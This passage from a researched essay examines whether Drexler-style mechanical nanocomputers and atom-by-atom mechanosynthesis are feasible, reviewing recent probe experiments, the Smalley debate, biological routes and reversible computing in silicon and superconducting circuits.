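Drexler's processors would produce a megawatt of heat per cubic centimetre if they filled the whole volume. His cooling system could remove a tenth of that, so processors could fill at most a tenth of the volume. The system pumps coolant through finely branching channels, and small particles of ice in the liquid absorb heat as they melt. It requires about 0.8 litres of coolant a second for each cubic centimetre. Rintamaki checked the cooling calculation and found it reasonable. At this density, a cubic centimetre would still carry out about 10^21 instructions a second. Heat therefore limits how tightly the processors can be packed, but does not undermine the case for their efficiency.

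Radiation can ruin a part by knocking out a few atoms. One processor weighs only about 10^-16 kilograms. At a natural background dose of about a thousandth of a joule per kilogram a year, it would absorb less than one electronvolt a year, while damage usually takes tens of electronvolts. A single processor might run for decades, but a gram of them could take thousands of hits a second. Like Yudkowsky, Rintamaki doubts Drexler's assumption that failures are immediate and visible, at least in large systems, and he recommends spare parts, internal sensors and long tests. These measures would increase size and energy use, but ordinary computers already cope with faulty components in similar ways.

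Slow clocks are a more basic drawback. Mechanical signals travel no faster than sound, about 10^4 metres a second in diamond, and Freitas puts the fastest switching at about 50 picoseconds. Friction is a reason to run even slower, since halving the speed of the link-and-joint computer halves the energy lost per operation, but it also doubles the number of devices needed to do the same work.

The extra devices would take up little room. A mechanical computer running at 100 megahertz would need 10^8 multipliers, or about 10^11 locks with the same allowances as before, to match the 10^16 FP4 operations per second of Microsoft's Maia 200. Each lock occupies about 6,000 cubic nanometres, so together they would fit in less than a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and weigh about 0.2 micrograms. But each lock's roughly 120,000 atoms must all be in the right place. A slow clock also delays any calculation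 whose steps must be done in sequence, however many devices work in parallel.

### What has been built

Mechanical computing works well at sizes people can see. Charles Babbage demonstrated a 2,000-part section of his Difference Engine in 1832, and Konrad Zuse completed the Z1, a mechanical digital computer, in 1938. In 1975 Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman made a machine out of Tinkertoys that played tic-tac-toe. Merkle and colleagues had not built a working system with their link-and-joint design at any scale, but they offer plans for a demonstration with 3D-printed links on pegboard. They also calculate that existing micromachining could fit the equivalent of 2,200 transistors on a chip 2.8 centimetres square, which would match Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971.

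Smaller devices have done single tasks. In 1990 engineers at the University of Minnesota made sliding NAND and NOR gates about 30 micrometres in size. In 1996 a group at IBM Zurich used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to push ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper step like beads on an abacus. The same year, another group used an atomic force microscope to switch a mechanical latch they had made, which was about 50 nanometres across and resembled one of Drexler's gates. In both 1996 experiments, a microscope much larger than the device supplied the motion, so neither showed how much energy a molecular computer with its own drive would lose.

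## Whether diamond-like machines can be built atom by atom

Each lock in the link-and-joint computer would need about 120,000 atoms, all in the right places. Drexler proposed to put them there by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine pushes a reactive molecule against a chosen spot to form a chemical bond. Long before anyone had done much mechanosynthesis, chemists and physicists argued about whether it could work. Experimenters have now carried out several such reactions, and the results are relevant to most of the objections.

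### One reaction, step by step

The most detailed results come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers include Freitas and Merkle as co-authors. The company uses a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which maps a surface by measuring the small current that crosses the gap between the surface and a sharp tip. A long-standing problem is that nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by putting the sharp tips on the surface instead of the probe. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of crystalline silicon tens of nanometres wide. The tips are molecules standing on the opposite surface, whose structure is known because chemists made them.

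Each of these tool molecules is a small cage of carbon atoms, arranged as in diamond, with a germanium atom at one corner. Three legs attach the cage to the surface. The germanium carries a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair so that it doesn't react too early. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these tools to put carbon on the silicon terrace, in a vacuum at 4 kelvin:

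1. Hydrogen covers the silicon and keeps it from reacting. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms, which leaves two silicon atoms each with an unused bond.
2. A higher voltage removes the iodine from a tool and exposes a reactive carbon atom.
3. The operators line the tool up with the two bare silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero and bring the two sides together. If nothing happens, they go 50 picometres closer on the next try, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
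4. The exposed carbon bonds to a silicon atom. When the operators pull the two sides apart, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair folds over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
5. The operators move to an unused tool, take an image of the result with it, and can then use it for the next reaction.

CBN uses each tool only once, but a factory would have to recharge its tools with fresh carbon. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle designed, on paper, a set of nine tools that could build diamond and recharge one another.

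Bringing the molecules closer together drives the reaction, as heat does in ordinary chemistry. For a simpler reaction, in which a tool pulls a hydrogen atom off the silicon, Barrera and colleagues calculated an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV at the larger of two separations. Thermal motion at 4 kelvin is far too weak to carry an atom over that barrier. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks to zero, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon because its energy there is about 2 eV lower.

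The cold also keeps the parts still. If a tool behaves like a spring of stiffness κ, thermal motion displaces it sideways by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT/κ).

Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so a tool that is off by half that distance may react with the wrong one. At room temperature, thermal motion typically moves a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by 0.02 nanometres. The likelihood of finding it 0.125 nanometres off, relative to finding it on target, is e^(−κd^2/2kT), or about 6 × 10^-9. With a tenth of the stiffness, the typical displacement grows to 0.064 nanometres and the relative likelihood to 0.15, which is too high for reliable placement. At 4 kelvin, thermal motion typically moves even the softer tool by only about 0.007 nanometres. Precise placement therefore needs either stiff tools, which Drexler's factories would rely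 on, or low temperatures, which CBN has mostly relied on.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic of mechanosynthesis was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. He named two problems, fat fingers and sticky fingers, in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, and made them famous in his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. The fat fingers problem is that a reaction involves an atom's neighbours as well as the atom itself, and a machine that held each of them with a separate finger would run out of room, because the fingers are also made of atoms. The sticky fingers problem is that an atom might stick to the finger and fail to come off in the right place.

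Smalley's doubts concerned the cubic nanometre around the reaction. He granted that above one nanometre, Drexler's picture of tiny robots "almost certainly will work", in a passage quoted in *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility* (Bishop 1997). His 2001 article declared self-replicating nanobots impossible, but as Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, both problems he raised are objections to mechanosynthesis and have nothing to do with self-replication.

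Drexler and Smalley debated whether molecular assemblers are possible in four letters published in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). Drexler wrote that no proposal had ever included fingers to grip individual atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would hold one another in place.

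Smalley answered that this moved the problem to larger pieces, each with several atoms to control. He agreed that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that enzymes need water and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, took his agreement as a concession. It was a narrow one, since Smalley was arguing that such a machine could not make these materials.

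Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the position, the molecules or the neighbouring groups, or choose something else to build. In his last letter, Smalley said that a robot arm pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

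CBN's experiments show that Drexler was right about the fingers. The tools hold the carbon pair by a single bond, in a vacuum, and need only a simple straight approach. The experiments also show that a tool can release the carbon, which the calculations did not clearly predict. Cowie and colleagues estimated the germanium-carbon bond at 5.200 eV and the silicon-carbon bond at 5.139 eV. Taken literally, this small difference means the carbon should stay on the tool, but in the experiments it nearly always ended up on the silicon.

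Smalley's warning about unwanted reactions holds up better. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on silicon without the protective hydrogen. The tool placed its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the carbon could settle in any of three arrangements. Often the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. CBN then changed the conditions, as Drexler had recommended. With hydrogen on the surface and only two atoms bare, the success rate rose to 93%. When the chemists replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

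The list of operations can grow, but it is still short. CBN's tools can remove hydrogen or silicon, place a pair of carbon atoms, and add a second pair to make a four-atom chain, but none of these structures is diamond.

### Soft machines and restless surfaces

Richard Jones, a British physicist who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), made a different case against Drexler. He accepted that the designs might not break any physical law, but thought they were poorly suited to the nanoscale, where surfaces stick together and thermal motion shakes everything. Cells use both effects. Their parts find one another by random motion, stick where their surfaces match, and work by changing shape. Jones thought engineers would do better to copy these methods than to build rigid gears.

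A commenter in the forum thread *For FAI*, who works in biology, describes the soft machinery of cells, which use a few dozen standard building blocks, tolerate errors at every stage, and spend a great deal of energy on upkeep. The commenter estimates that about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong amino acid somewhere. Another participant replied that jets don't resemble birds either. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't help much with getting started, because the only molecular machines anyone can now make in large numbers are soft ones.

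The spring formula answers Jones's point about thermal motion, at least for stiff parts. A layer of hydrogen partly addresses stickiness by making silicon or diamond much less reactive, and CBN's carbon pairs stayed unchanged on such a surface for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. But a working factory would have to keep its interior just as clean while taking in raw materials and sending out products, and CBN's experiments in sealed vacuum chambers don't test that.

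Jones also warned that surfaces rearrange themselves. Atoms at the edge of a crystal have unused bonds and often shift to pair up, so a small part may not keep the shape its designer drew. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the leftover atoms moved and formed a new pair across the gap. In another case, several pairs seemed to re-form while the microscope was scanning them. These experiments used bare silicon, which rearranges more easily than hydrogen-covered diamond. Still, a designer has to predict these shifts or find them by testing.

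Philip Moriarty, who moves atoms with scanning probes at the University of Nottingham, discussed the practical problems with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in a correspondence that Jones published in 2005. Moriarty agreed that a probe could make and break single bonds mechanically, but he asked how anyone would get from there to a general manufacturing method. For example, he asked how experimenters would know the structure of their tip and what would stop atoms from moving after they had placed them. Phoenix argued that builders needed only a small set of reliable reactions, repeated many times. CBN's inverted microscope largely solves the problem of knowing the tip's structure, but nobody has yet shown that a small set of reactions is enough to build a machine part.

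*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 US National Research Council review requested by Congress, neither endorsed Drexler's factories nor called them impossible. The committee found that researchers could calculate the factories' performance in theory, but could not reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding research that tied the models to experiments.

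In 2008, Britain's public research funder gave Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years to try the reactions that Freitas and Merkle had proposed for diamond. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth mechanically at about 5 kelvin, but did not get as far as building with carbon on diamond.

### What experimenters have placed so far

In 1989, IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms. They slid the atoms across cold nickel, to which xenon sticks only weakly, so they didn't have to make or break strong chemical bonds. The work took many hours, if not days, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers 'reprogram' materials by quickly rearranging their atoms* (2026).

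Hydrogen lithography extended this work to strong bonds in the 1990s. Electrons from an STM tip knock hydrogen atoms off silicon, and a gas then reacts with the bare spots. Researchers have used this method to make transistors around single phosphorus atoms. However, the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and the method can place atoms of only a few elements exactly.

Purely mechanical bond-making came later, in 2003, when Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope into cold silicon, pulled out a single atom and put one back. Five years later, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped silicon atoms from a tip with tin atoms in a surface at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with a dozen atoms in about an hour and a half.

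| Operation | Temperature | Largest pattern | Speed or success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding xenon over nickel (IBM, 1989) | about 4 K | 35 atoms | many hours |
| Swapping tin and silicon atoms (Sugimoto and colleagues, 2008) | room temperature | 12 atoms | 1.5 hours |
| Pulling hydrogen off silicon (Barrera and colleagues) | 4.4 K | single atoms | 27 of 28 attempts |
| Placing carbon pairs on bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | 4 K | about 5 reactions in a row | 107 of 197 |
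| Placing carbon pairs on hydrogen-covered silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | 4 K | 18 atoms | 184 of 197 |
| Removing silicon with the redesigned tool (Blue and colleagues) | 4 K and 77 K | about 10 atoms | 163 of 163 |
| Shifting chromium inside a crystal (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | room temperature | over 40,000 defects | 40 minutes |

The high speed in the last row, about 17 defects a second, is weak evidence of how fast mechanosynthesis could become, because the method adds no atoms and can't build a new part. A team at MIT, Oak Ridge and other institutions steered an electron beam through a crystal about 13 nanometres thick and pushed columns of chromium atoms out of their normal positions. The method is fast because the crystal already exists and the same small change works everywhere in it.

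AI already operates some of these microscopes. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated STM at Oak Ridge that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that an AI there spent more than 25 hours moving molecules to make a single structure. Automation saves the operator work, but the microscope still has to move the molecules one at a time.

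CBN's carbon patterns are the closest thing so far to what Drexler proposed. The company identifies its products mainly by comparing real images with simulated ones, with changes in the tool as supporting evidence. The images match well for the carbon pairs, but for the four-carbon chain the simulation predicts a dark line that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute this to limited resolution. Work by other laboratories would be especially useful because CBN wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and keeps the data behind its paper on bare silicon as intellectual property.

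Errors become more of a problem as structures grow. Cowie and colleagues also built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84%. Multiplied together, these give about a 70% chance of getting the whole pattern right. The last step has the lowest rate, although 32 attempts are too few to be sure it is harder. The carbon already in place is one likely cause of failure there, since a new pair of atoms can bond to the wrong neighbour. Smalley worried about this kind of crowding around the reaction.

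Building a lock of 120,000 atoms two atoms at a time would take 60,000 steps. An even chance of making one without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 87,000 per step, nearly 6,000 times lower than CBN's rate for a single carbon pair. Even the 163 removals without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 2%.

Correcting mistakes would greatly relax this requirement. Blue and colleagues have made a start by picking up a stray silicon atom that one reaction had left behind. Mistakes are harder to correct once later atoms have buried them, so a builder would have to check the work often, which takes time.

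### How long one tip would take

Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10^23 atoms. A tip that placed one atom a second would need about 2 × 10^16 years to place them all, which is more than a million times the age of the universe. Smalley made the same argument in 2001, calculating that even a nanobot placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years.

Computers would be much easier to build atom by atom than bulk materials, because their useful parts could be so light. The table uses the sizes of Drexler's and Merkle's designs and assumes that every atom is placed separately. Its last column assumes a million operations a second, the rate Drexler claimed in his letters to Smalley.

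| Product | Atoms | One tip, one atom a second | One tip, a million atoms a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small manipulator | 2,596 | 43 minutes | 0.003 seconds |
| Rod-logic processor with a million gates | 5 × 10^9 | 160 years | 1.4 hours |
| Link-and-joint computer matching Microsoft's Maia 200 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 380 million years | 380 years |
| 12 grams of carbon | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^16 years | 2 × 10^10 years |

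Building the equivalent of one Maia 200 in a week would take 20 billion tips at one atom a second, or 20,000 tips at Drexler's rate. IBM's Millipede project in the 2000s put about 4,000 tips on a chip, but those tips stored data by denting plastic and didn't handle single atoms. CBN's cycle is far slower than one atom a second, because the operators take a new image after each approach.

Any useful output therefore depends on vast numbers of tips working at once, and Drexler's plan was for the first machines to build the rest. How quickly their numbers could grow is a manufacturing question, but the first machine need not take long to build. In the first row of the table, a single microscope placing two atoms a step, at one step an hour, would finish a 2,596-atom manipulator in about eight weeks. Doing so would require an error rate around 120 times lower than CBN's, or good error correction,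 as well as many reactions that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Starting from proteins and DNA

In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal investigated the "diamondoid bacteria" that Yudkowsky had used as an example of what a superintelligence might build. titotal found a small body of theory, much of it from Freitas, Merkle and their collaborators, and very little experimental work, and concluded that even an advanced AI would need a long programme of laboratory research. CBN's carbon patterns have since made part of this assessment out of date. But they don't refute the conclusion, because the paper reporting the 18-atom pattern has 47 authors and builds on years of work on probes and tool molecules.

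Some people who replied to titotal argued about how much of that laboratory work better simulation could replace. Others said that diamond was only an illustration and that an AI could start with biology. Yudkowsky and Soares also start there, as did Drexler in both *Nanosystems* and his 2003 letters.

Biology's great advantage is that it can use huge numbers of molecules at once. A gram of a medium-sized protein contains about 10^19 molecules. If each could add one carbon atom a second, together they would place 12 grams of carbon in less than a day. Ribosomes are also accurate. If a tenth of large proteins have an error and a large protein has 500 amino acids, ribosomes get about one amino acid in 5,000 wrong, an error rate some 300 times lower than CBN's for carbon pairs.

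Designers have also become good at making new molecules of this kind. Since 2006 they have folded long strands of DNA into planned shapes about 100 nanometres across, using a couple of hundred short strands as staples. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps of about 0.04 nanometres. AI programs now design proteins that fold into shapes not found in nature. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, Ventura (2026) counts DNA folding and protein design among the existing foundations for Drexler's programme, but still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

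An average distance can be precise while the parts swing widely around it, and proteins are soft. The stiffness of a square arm of thickness a and length L, pushed sideways at its end, is

κ = E a^4 / (4L^3),

where E measures how stiff the material is. For diamond E is about 1,000 gigapascals, and for a typical protein it is around 3. A diamond arm 5 nanometres thick and 20 long has a stiffness of about 20 newtons per metre and wanders by 0.015 nanometres at room temperature. A protein arm of the same size wanders by 0.27 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. To reach 10 newtons per metre, it would have to be nearly as thick as it is long. That isn't impossible, and enzymes get around the problem by gripping their target closely, so that they needn't reach across a gap. But a grip of that kind fits one target, while a factory needs an arm that can work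 at many sites.

The change from water to vacuum is harder to get around. CBN's exposed carbon survives only because the chamber contains almost nothing for it to react with. In water, it would react with the water molecules long before it reached the workpiece. Smalley did overstate how narrow the chemistry in water is. In 2016 Frances Arnold's group at the California Institute of Technology evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known living thing does. But that enzyme makes small molecules that float away and doesn't build a solid part at planned positions.

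A superintelligence following the biological route would therefore need intermediate materials that are stiffer than protein but made by reactions that work in a liquid. Drexler's stages allow for such materials, and bone and shell show that proteins can control the growth of hard minerals, but a designer can't learn from either which reactions to use. If the superintelligence went straight to scanning probes, it could skip the soft materials and start from reactions that already work, but it would begin with a few probe tips instead of 10^19 molecules.

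## Reversible logic in silicon and in superconductors

Ordinary chip plants can make reversible circuits from silicon transistors, and a few laboratories make them from superconductors, so reversible computing doesn't require molecular factories. Both kinds of circuit save energy as the mechanical designs do, by working slowly and undoing each step.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer himself noticed that a computer could avoid erasing bits by setting aside everything it no longer needed. He thought this only postponed the problem until the memory was full, as Frank (2018) recounts in *Back to the Future*, an extended argument for reversible computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to empty the memory again. Any program can run in three stages:

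1. The computer runs the program forwards and records whatever each step would normally have erased.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This step is reversible, because the old contents were known to be blank.
3. It runs the program backwards. Each step uses up its own record, and the memory returns to its starting state.

The method leaves only the input and the answer at the end. It takes about twice as many steps, which is a modest overhead, but its record of discarded bits grows with the length of the program. For a processor that would otherwise discard 64 bits at each of a billion steps a second, the record would grow by 8 gigabytes every second.

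Bennett and others later found ways to save memory by running more steps. In Bennett's 1989 scheme, the computer divides the program into segments and saves a checkpoint of its whole state at the end of each. Once the second checkpoint exists, the computer can run the first segment in reverse to clear the first checkpoint. Applying this method to groups of segments, and to groups of groups, gives the following trade-off for a program of 1,024 segments.

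| Method | Segment runs, forwards or backwards | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint until the end | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Work in 32 groups of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Pair segments, then pairs of pairs, and so on | 59,049 | 11 |

Each run must also clear its own small record, which roughly doubles the work again. A reversible computer using the middle method would therefore take about eight times as many steps as an ordinary one, and would save energy only if each step lost less than an eighth as much energy as an ordinary step.

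Reversible computers can still use familiar logic gates such as AND and OR. These gates lose information only if they destroy their inputs or overwrite an output that could have been either 0 or 1. Frank's OR gate keeps its inputs and starts with its output at 0. A driving signal then rises slowly, and the output rises with it if either input is 1. After later gates have used the result, the driving signal falls and takes the output back to 0. The inputs must stay fixed until the output has returned to 0.

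### Charging slowly

An ordinary circuit loses half of CV^2 when it charges a capacitor, because it applies the full supply voltage at once. Adiabatic charging raises the voltage gradually instead, over a time T. The capacitor keeps up, so the voltage across the switch's resistance R stays small. A charge CV flows as a steady current CV/T, and the heat is

E = (CV/T)^2 × R × T = (RC/T) × CV^2.

This holds as long as T is much longer than RC. Ten times slower means ten times less heat.

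A transistor gate and five micrometres of wire have a combined capacitance of about 1 femtofarad. With a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a supply of 0.7 volts, RC is 10 picoseconds and CV^2 is 490 attojoules. An ordinary switch loses 245 attojoules. Ramping the voltage over 1 nanosecond loses about 5 attojoules, and ramping it over 10 nanoseconds loses about 0.5, which is close to the reliability limit for a conventional switch.

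Slowing down further eventually stops helping, because transistors leak. If a leakage current I flows throughout the ramp, it wastes a further I × V × T, which grows with T. Adding the two losses and finding the minimum gives

best T = C × √(RV/I), and lowest loss = 2CV × √(RIV).

The best possible saving over an ordinary switch is a quarter of the square root of the ratio of the transistor's off resistance, V/I, to its on resistance, R. In the example, with a leakage of 10 nanoamps, the best ramp lasts 0.8 nanoseconds and cuts the loss 21-fold. With 10 picoamps, it lasts 26 nanoseconds and cuts the loss 660-fold. So cutting leakage a thousandfold increases the saving only about 30-fold, and the circuit has to run 30 times slower to get it.

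Frank and a student simulated a complete family of circuits of this kind and calculated losses as low as 1 electronvolt per transistor per cycle. That is about 0.16 attojoules, roughly 200 to 300 times less than a transistor uses to switch today. Losses this low require the design to follow strict rules. For example, a circuit must never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, because the charge then rushes through and its energy turns into heat. According to Frank, most published "adiabatic" circuits break at least one of these rules and lose far more energy than necessary.

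The recovered energy also has to be stored, usually in a resonator, which passes energy back and forth between the chip's capacitors and another store, such as a coil. A simple resonator producing a sine wave loses about πCV^2/4Q per cycle, where Q is its quality factor, while an ordinary circuit loses CV^2 over the same cycle. A hundredfold saving therefore needs a Q of about 80, even if the logic itself loses nothing. Coils made on silicon chips typically have a Q of 10 or 20, which would limit the saving to between 13-fold and 25-fold. Frank lists very high-quality oscillators among the main unsolved problems, along with better transistors.

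### Vaire's test chip

Frank worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s. The London startup Vaire Computing has since built the most advanced silicon test of reversible logic so far, a chip called Ice River. It puts the resonant power supply on the same chip as the logic, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

Before the chip arrived, Vaire's simulations predicted a 50% energy saving, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. The measured savings were lower. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, with data moving at 500 megahertz. These factors make sense as the ordinary circuit's energy use divided by the new one's, which would mean savings of 44% for the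 capacitors and 29% for the adder. The adder's saving agrees with the figure of about 30% in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. Quantum Zeitgeist instead describes the factors as multiples of the energy an ordinary circuit would waste, which can't be right, since no circuit recovers more energy than it was given.

A 29% saving is real but small. Vaire made the chip in a 22-nanometre process, a generation that Intel introduced in 2012, and moving an ordinary adder to today's best process would probably save more. The comparison also seems to be with a similar circuit driven by an ordinary square wave. Reversible logic usually needs more transistors than conventional logic for the same job, so the advantage over the best conventional adder could be smaller still. Ice River does show that an on-chip resonator can return more energy than it takes to run, at a useful speed and in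 a standard factory process, without any new material or new transistor.

Vaire plans to focus its second chip on the logic, which it kept simple in the first. The company is aiming for 1 gigahertz and, according to AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing*, sees a route to production chips this decade. Its chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, seems to expect almost no one else to write reversible software from scratch. The company plans to hide the reversible parts behind a conventional interface so that existing software runs unchanged.

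### Trading chips for electricity

Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. Earley must have meant power, because the energy lost per operation only halves. Two chips at half speed would then do the work of one at full speed using half the power. This arrangement suits AI because much of its arithmetic can run in parallel. Cooler chips can also sit closer together.

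The drawback is the cost of the second chip. Suppose a one-kilowatt accelerator costs $30,000 and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Over five years, it would use $3,500 of electricity. Replacing it with a pair running at half speed would save $1,750 in electricity but cost another $30,000. This is why Frank himself thought adiabatic CMOS was too slow to bring much overall benefit soon, unless low-leakage transistors became much cheaper.

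The larger savings in the worked example make the problem worse. A 26-nanosecond ramp, with time to hold the signal and bring it down again, allows a clock of about 10 megahertz. Matching a chip that runs at 2 gigahertz would take about 200 times as many circuits, not counting the extra circuits that reversible logic needs. A superintelligence with plenty of chips but too little electricity might accept that. One that was short of chips, as a rapidly growing AI might well be, would do better to run them fast and accept the extra heat.

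### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors carry current without resistance, which removes the main loss in the wires. Superconducting circuits use Josephson junctions as switches. These are thin barriers between two superconductors that can carry current up to a limit without a voltage. Magnetic flux through a superconducting loop comes in fixed units called flux quanta, so a loop can store a bit as the presence or absence of one quantum, or as the direction of its circulating current.

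In a presentation on the superconducting chip foundry at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Johnson (2026) gives the two best-known figures for superconducting logic: clock rates above 100 gigahertz and about 10^-21 joules per bit operation. No single circuit achieves both. Single-flux-quantum logic, which sends flux quanta through junctions as abrupt pulses, reaches the high clock rates. The adiabatic quantum flux parametron (AQFP) reaches the low energy. It changes the energy landscape of a loop gradually and usually runs at a few gigahertz.

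All of this happens at about 4 kelvin, and pumping heat from there up to room temperature takes work. For a perfect refrigerator, the work per joule removed is

(T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold = (300 − 4)/4 = 74 joules.

Real machines need several times more. Loss (2026), in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, assumes about 330 joules per joule removed.

Cooling a computer does not get around the Landauer limit, even though the limit is proportional to temperature. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvin releases 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to remove that heat, and a real one uses more. Cold circuits do have other advantages. Thermal noise is weaker, so smaller signals are reliable, and the wires lose almost no energy.

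Including the energy for cooling, an AQFP operation takes about 0.33 attojoules. That is roughly 100 times less than a present transistor uses to switch, but only slightly less than a transistor would use at its reliability limit. In the fast logic, a pulse passing through a junction typically loses around 2 × 10^-19 joules, or 66 attojoules including cooling, which is more than a present transistor uses.

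Circuits that erase no information can lose less energy than the Landauer limit for irreversible logic. Frank cites superconducting devices from Vasili Semenov's group that did so, measured per device. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) simulates gates that still erase some information. One operation, which clears a bit only when a second bit is 0, dissipated an average of 54 kT, while the theoretical minimum for a comparable gate is 0.35 kT. Most of the loss came from letting the circuit's state slide down an energy slope and settle. A second version used the momentum of the moving state and was faster and more accurate without using more energy.

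Loss proposes a different reversible device, in which the spins of single charges in a semiconductor act as ordinary bits. Small voltage pulses flip one spin only if its two neighbours are both in the right state, and gates of this kind can be combined into any reversible circuit. In simulation, a gate takes 172 nanoseconds and loses about 5 × 10^-21 joules. Loss calculates a hundredfold energy advantage over a comparable silicon gate, after accounting for cooling. But the gate fails about 0.5% of the time, and the error correction he considers multiplies the hardware by 81, which would cancel nearly all of that advantage. With better materials and smaller pulses, he expects the advantage before error correction to reach 30,000-fold.

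### A vortex as a memory bit

*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest energies for a superconducting bit. A magnetic field can pass through a thin superconducting film in threads called vortices, each carrying one flux quantum with a current circling around it. Vortices tend to get stuck at flaws in the film. If two flaws lie a few nanometres apart, a vortex can sit at either one, and its position can stand for 0 or 1.

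Fridman and colleagues cooled a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick to 4.2 kelvin and used an alternating current to push a vortex back and forth. A magnetic sensor on a sharp tip, 300 nanometres above the strip, could follow movements of less than a nanometre. They used the force and the delay in the vortex's response to calculate the energy lost, because measuring so little heat directly would have been unrealistic. At one pair of flaws, the energy lost in a round trip was as little as four times the Landauer limit.

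A full trip includes two jumps, whereas erasing a bit takes at most one, and half the time it takes none because the vortex is already in the right place. Based on the number of jumps, an erasure should take a quarter as much energy on average. But this vortex also jumps on its own several thousand times a second, so it can't hold a bit during a slow cycle. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure at 150 kilohertz, fast enough to finish before the vortex jumps on its own, and got about five times the Landauer limit. They expect about ten times the limit at 250 megahertz.

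A memory that loses its data within a millisecond isn't much use without constant refreshing. Other pairs of flaws had higher barriers and could hold a bit for days or much longer, but moving the vortex took more work. The figures also exclude the circuits that would write and read the bit.

The table adds refrigeration to each figure, at 330 joules per joule removed. The operations differ, so it is only a rough comparison.

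| | Energy lost in the device | With cooling | Time or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present transistor | 30–50 aJ | none needed | gigahertz |
| Transistor at the reliability limit | 0.4 aJ | none needed | – |
| AQFP operation (Johnson) | 0.001 aJ | 0.33 aJ | a few gigahertz |
| Conditional erasure, simulated (Tang and colleagues), at 4 K | 0.003 aJ | 1 aJ | under a nanosecond |
| Three-spin gate, simulated (Loss) | 0.005 aJ | 1.6 aJ | 172 nanoseconds |
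| Vortex erasure, simulated (Fridman and colleagues) | 0.0002 aJ | 0.07 aJ | 150 kilohertz |

### Where the memory would go

Superconducting computers are limited more by memory density than by energy. Stockholm University's *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory* calls the lack of dense memory the technology's main bottleneck. Standard superconducting memory takes about 100 square micrometres per bit. Shrinking the loop that stores each bit doesn't help, because a smaller loop needs a larger current to hold a flux quantum.

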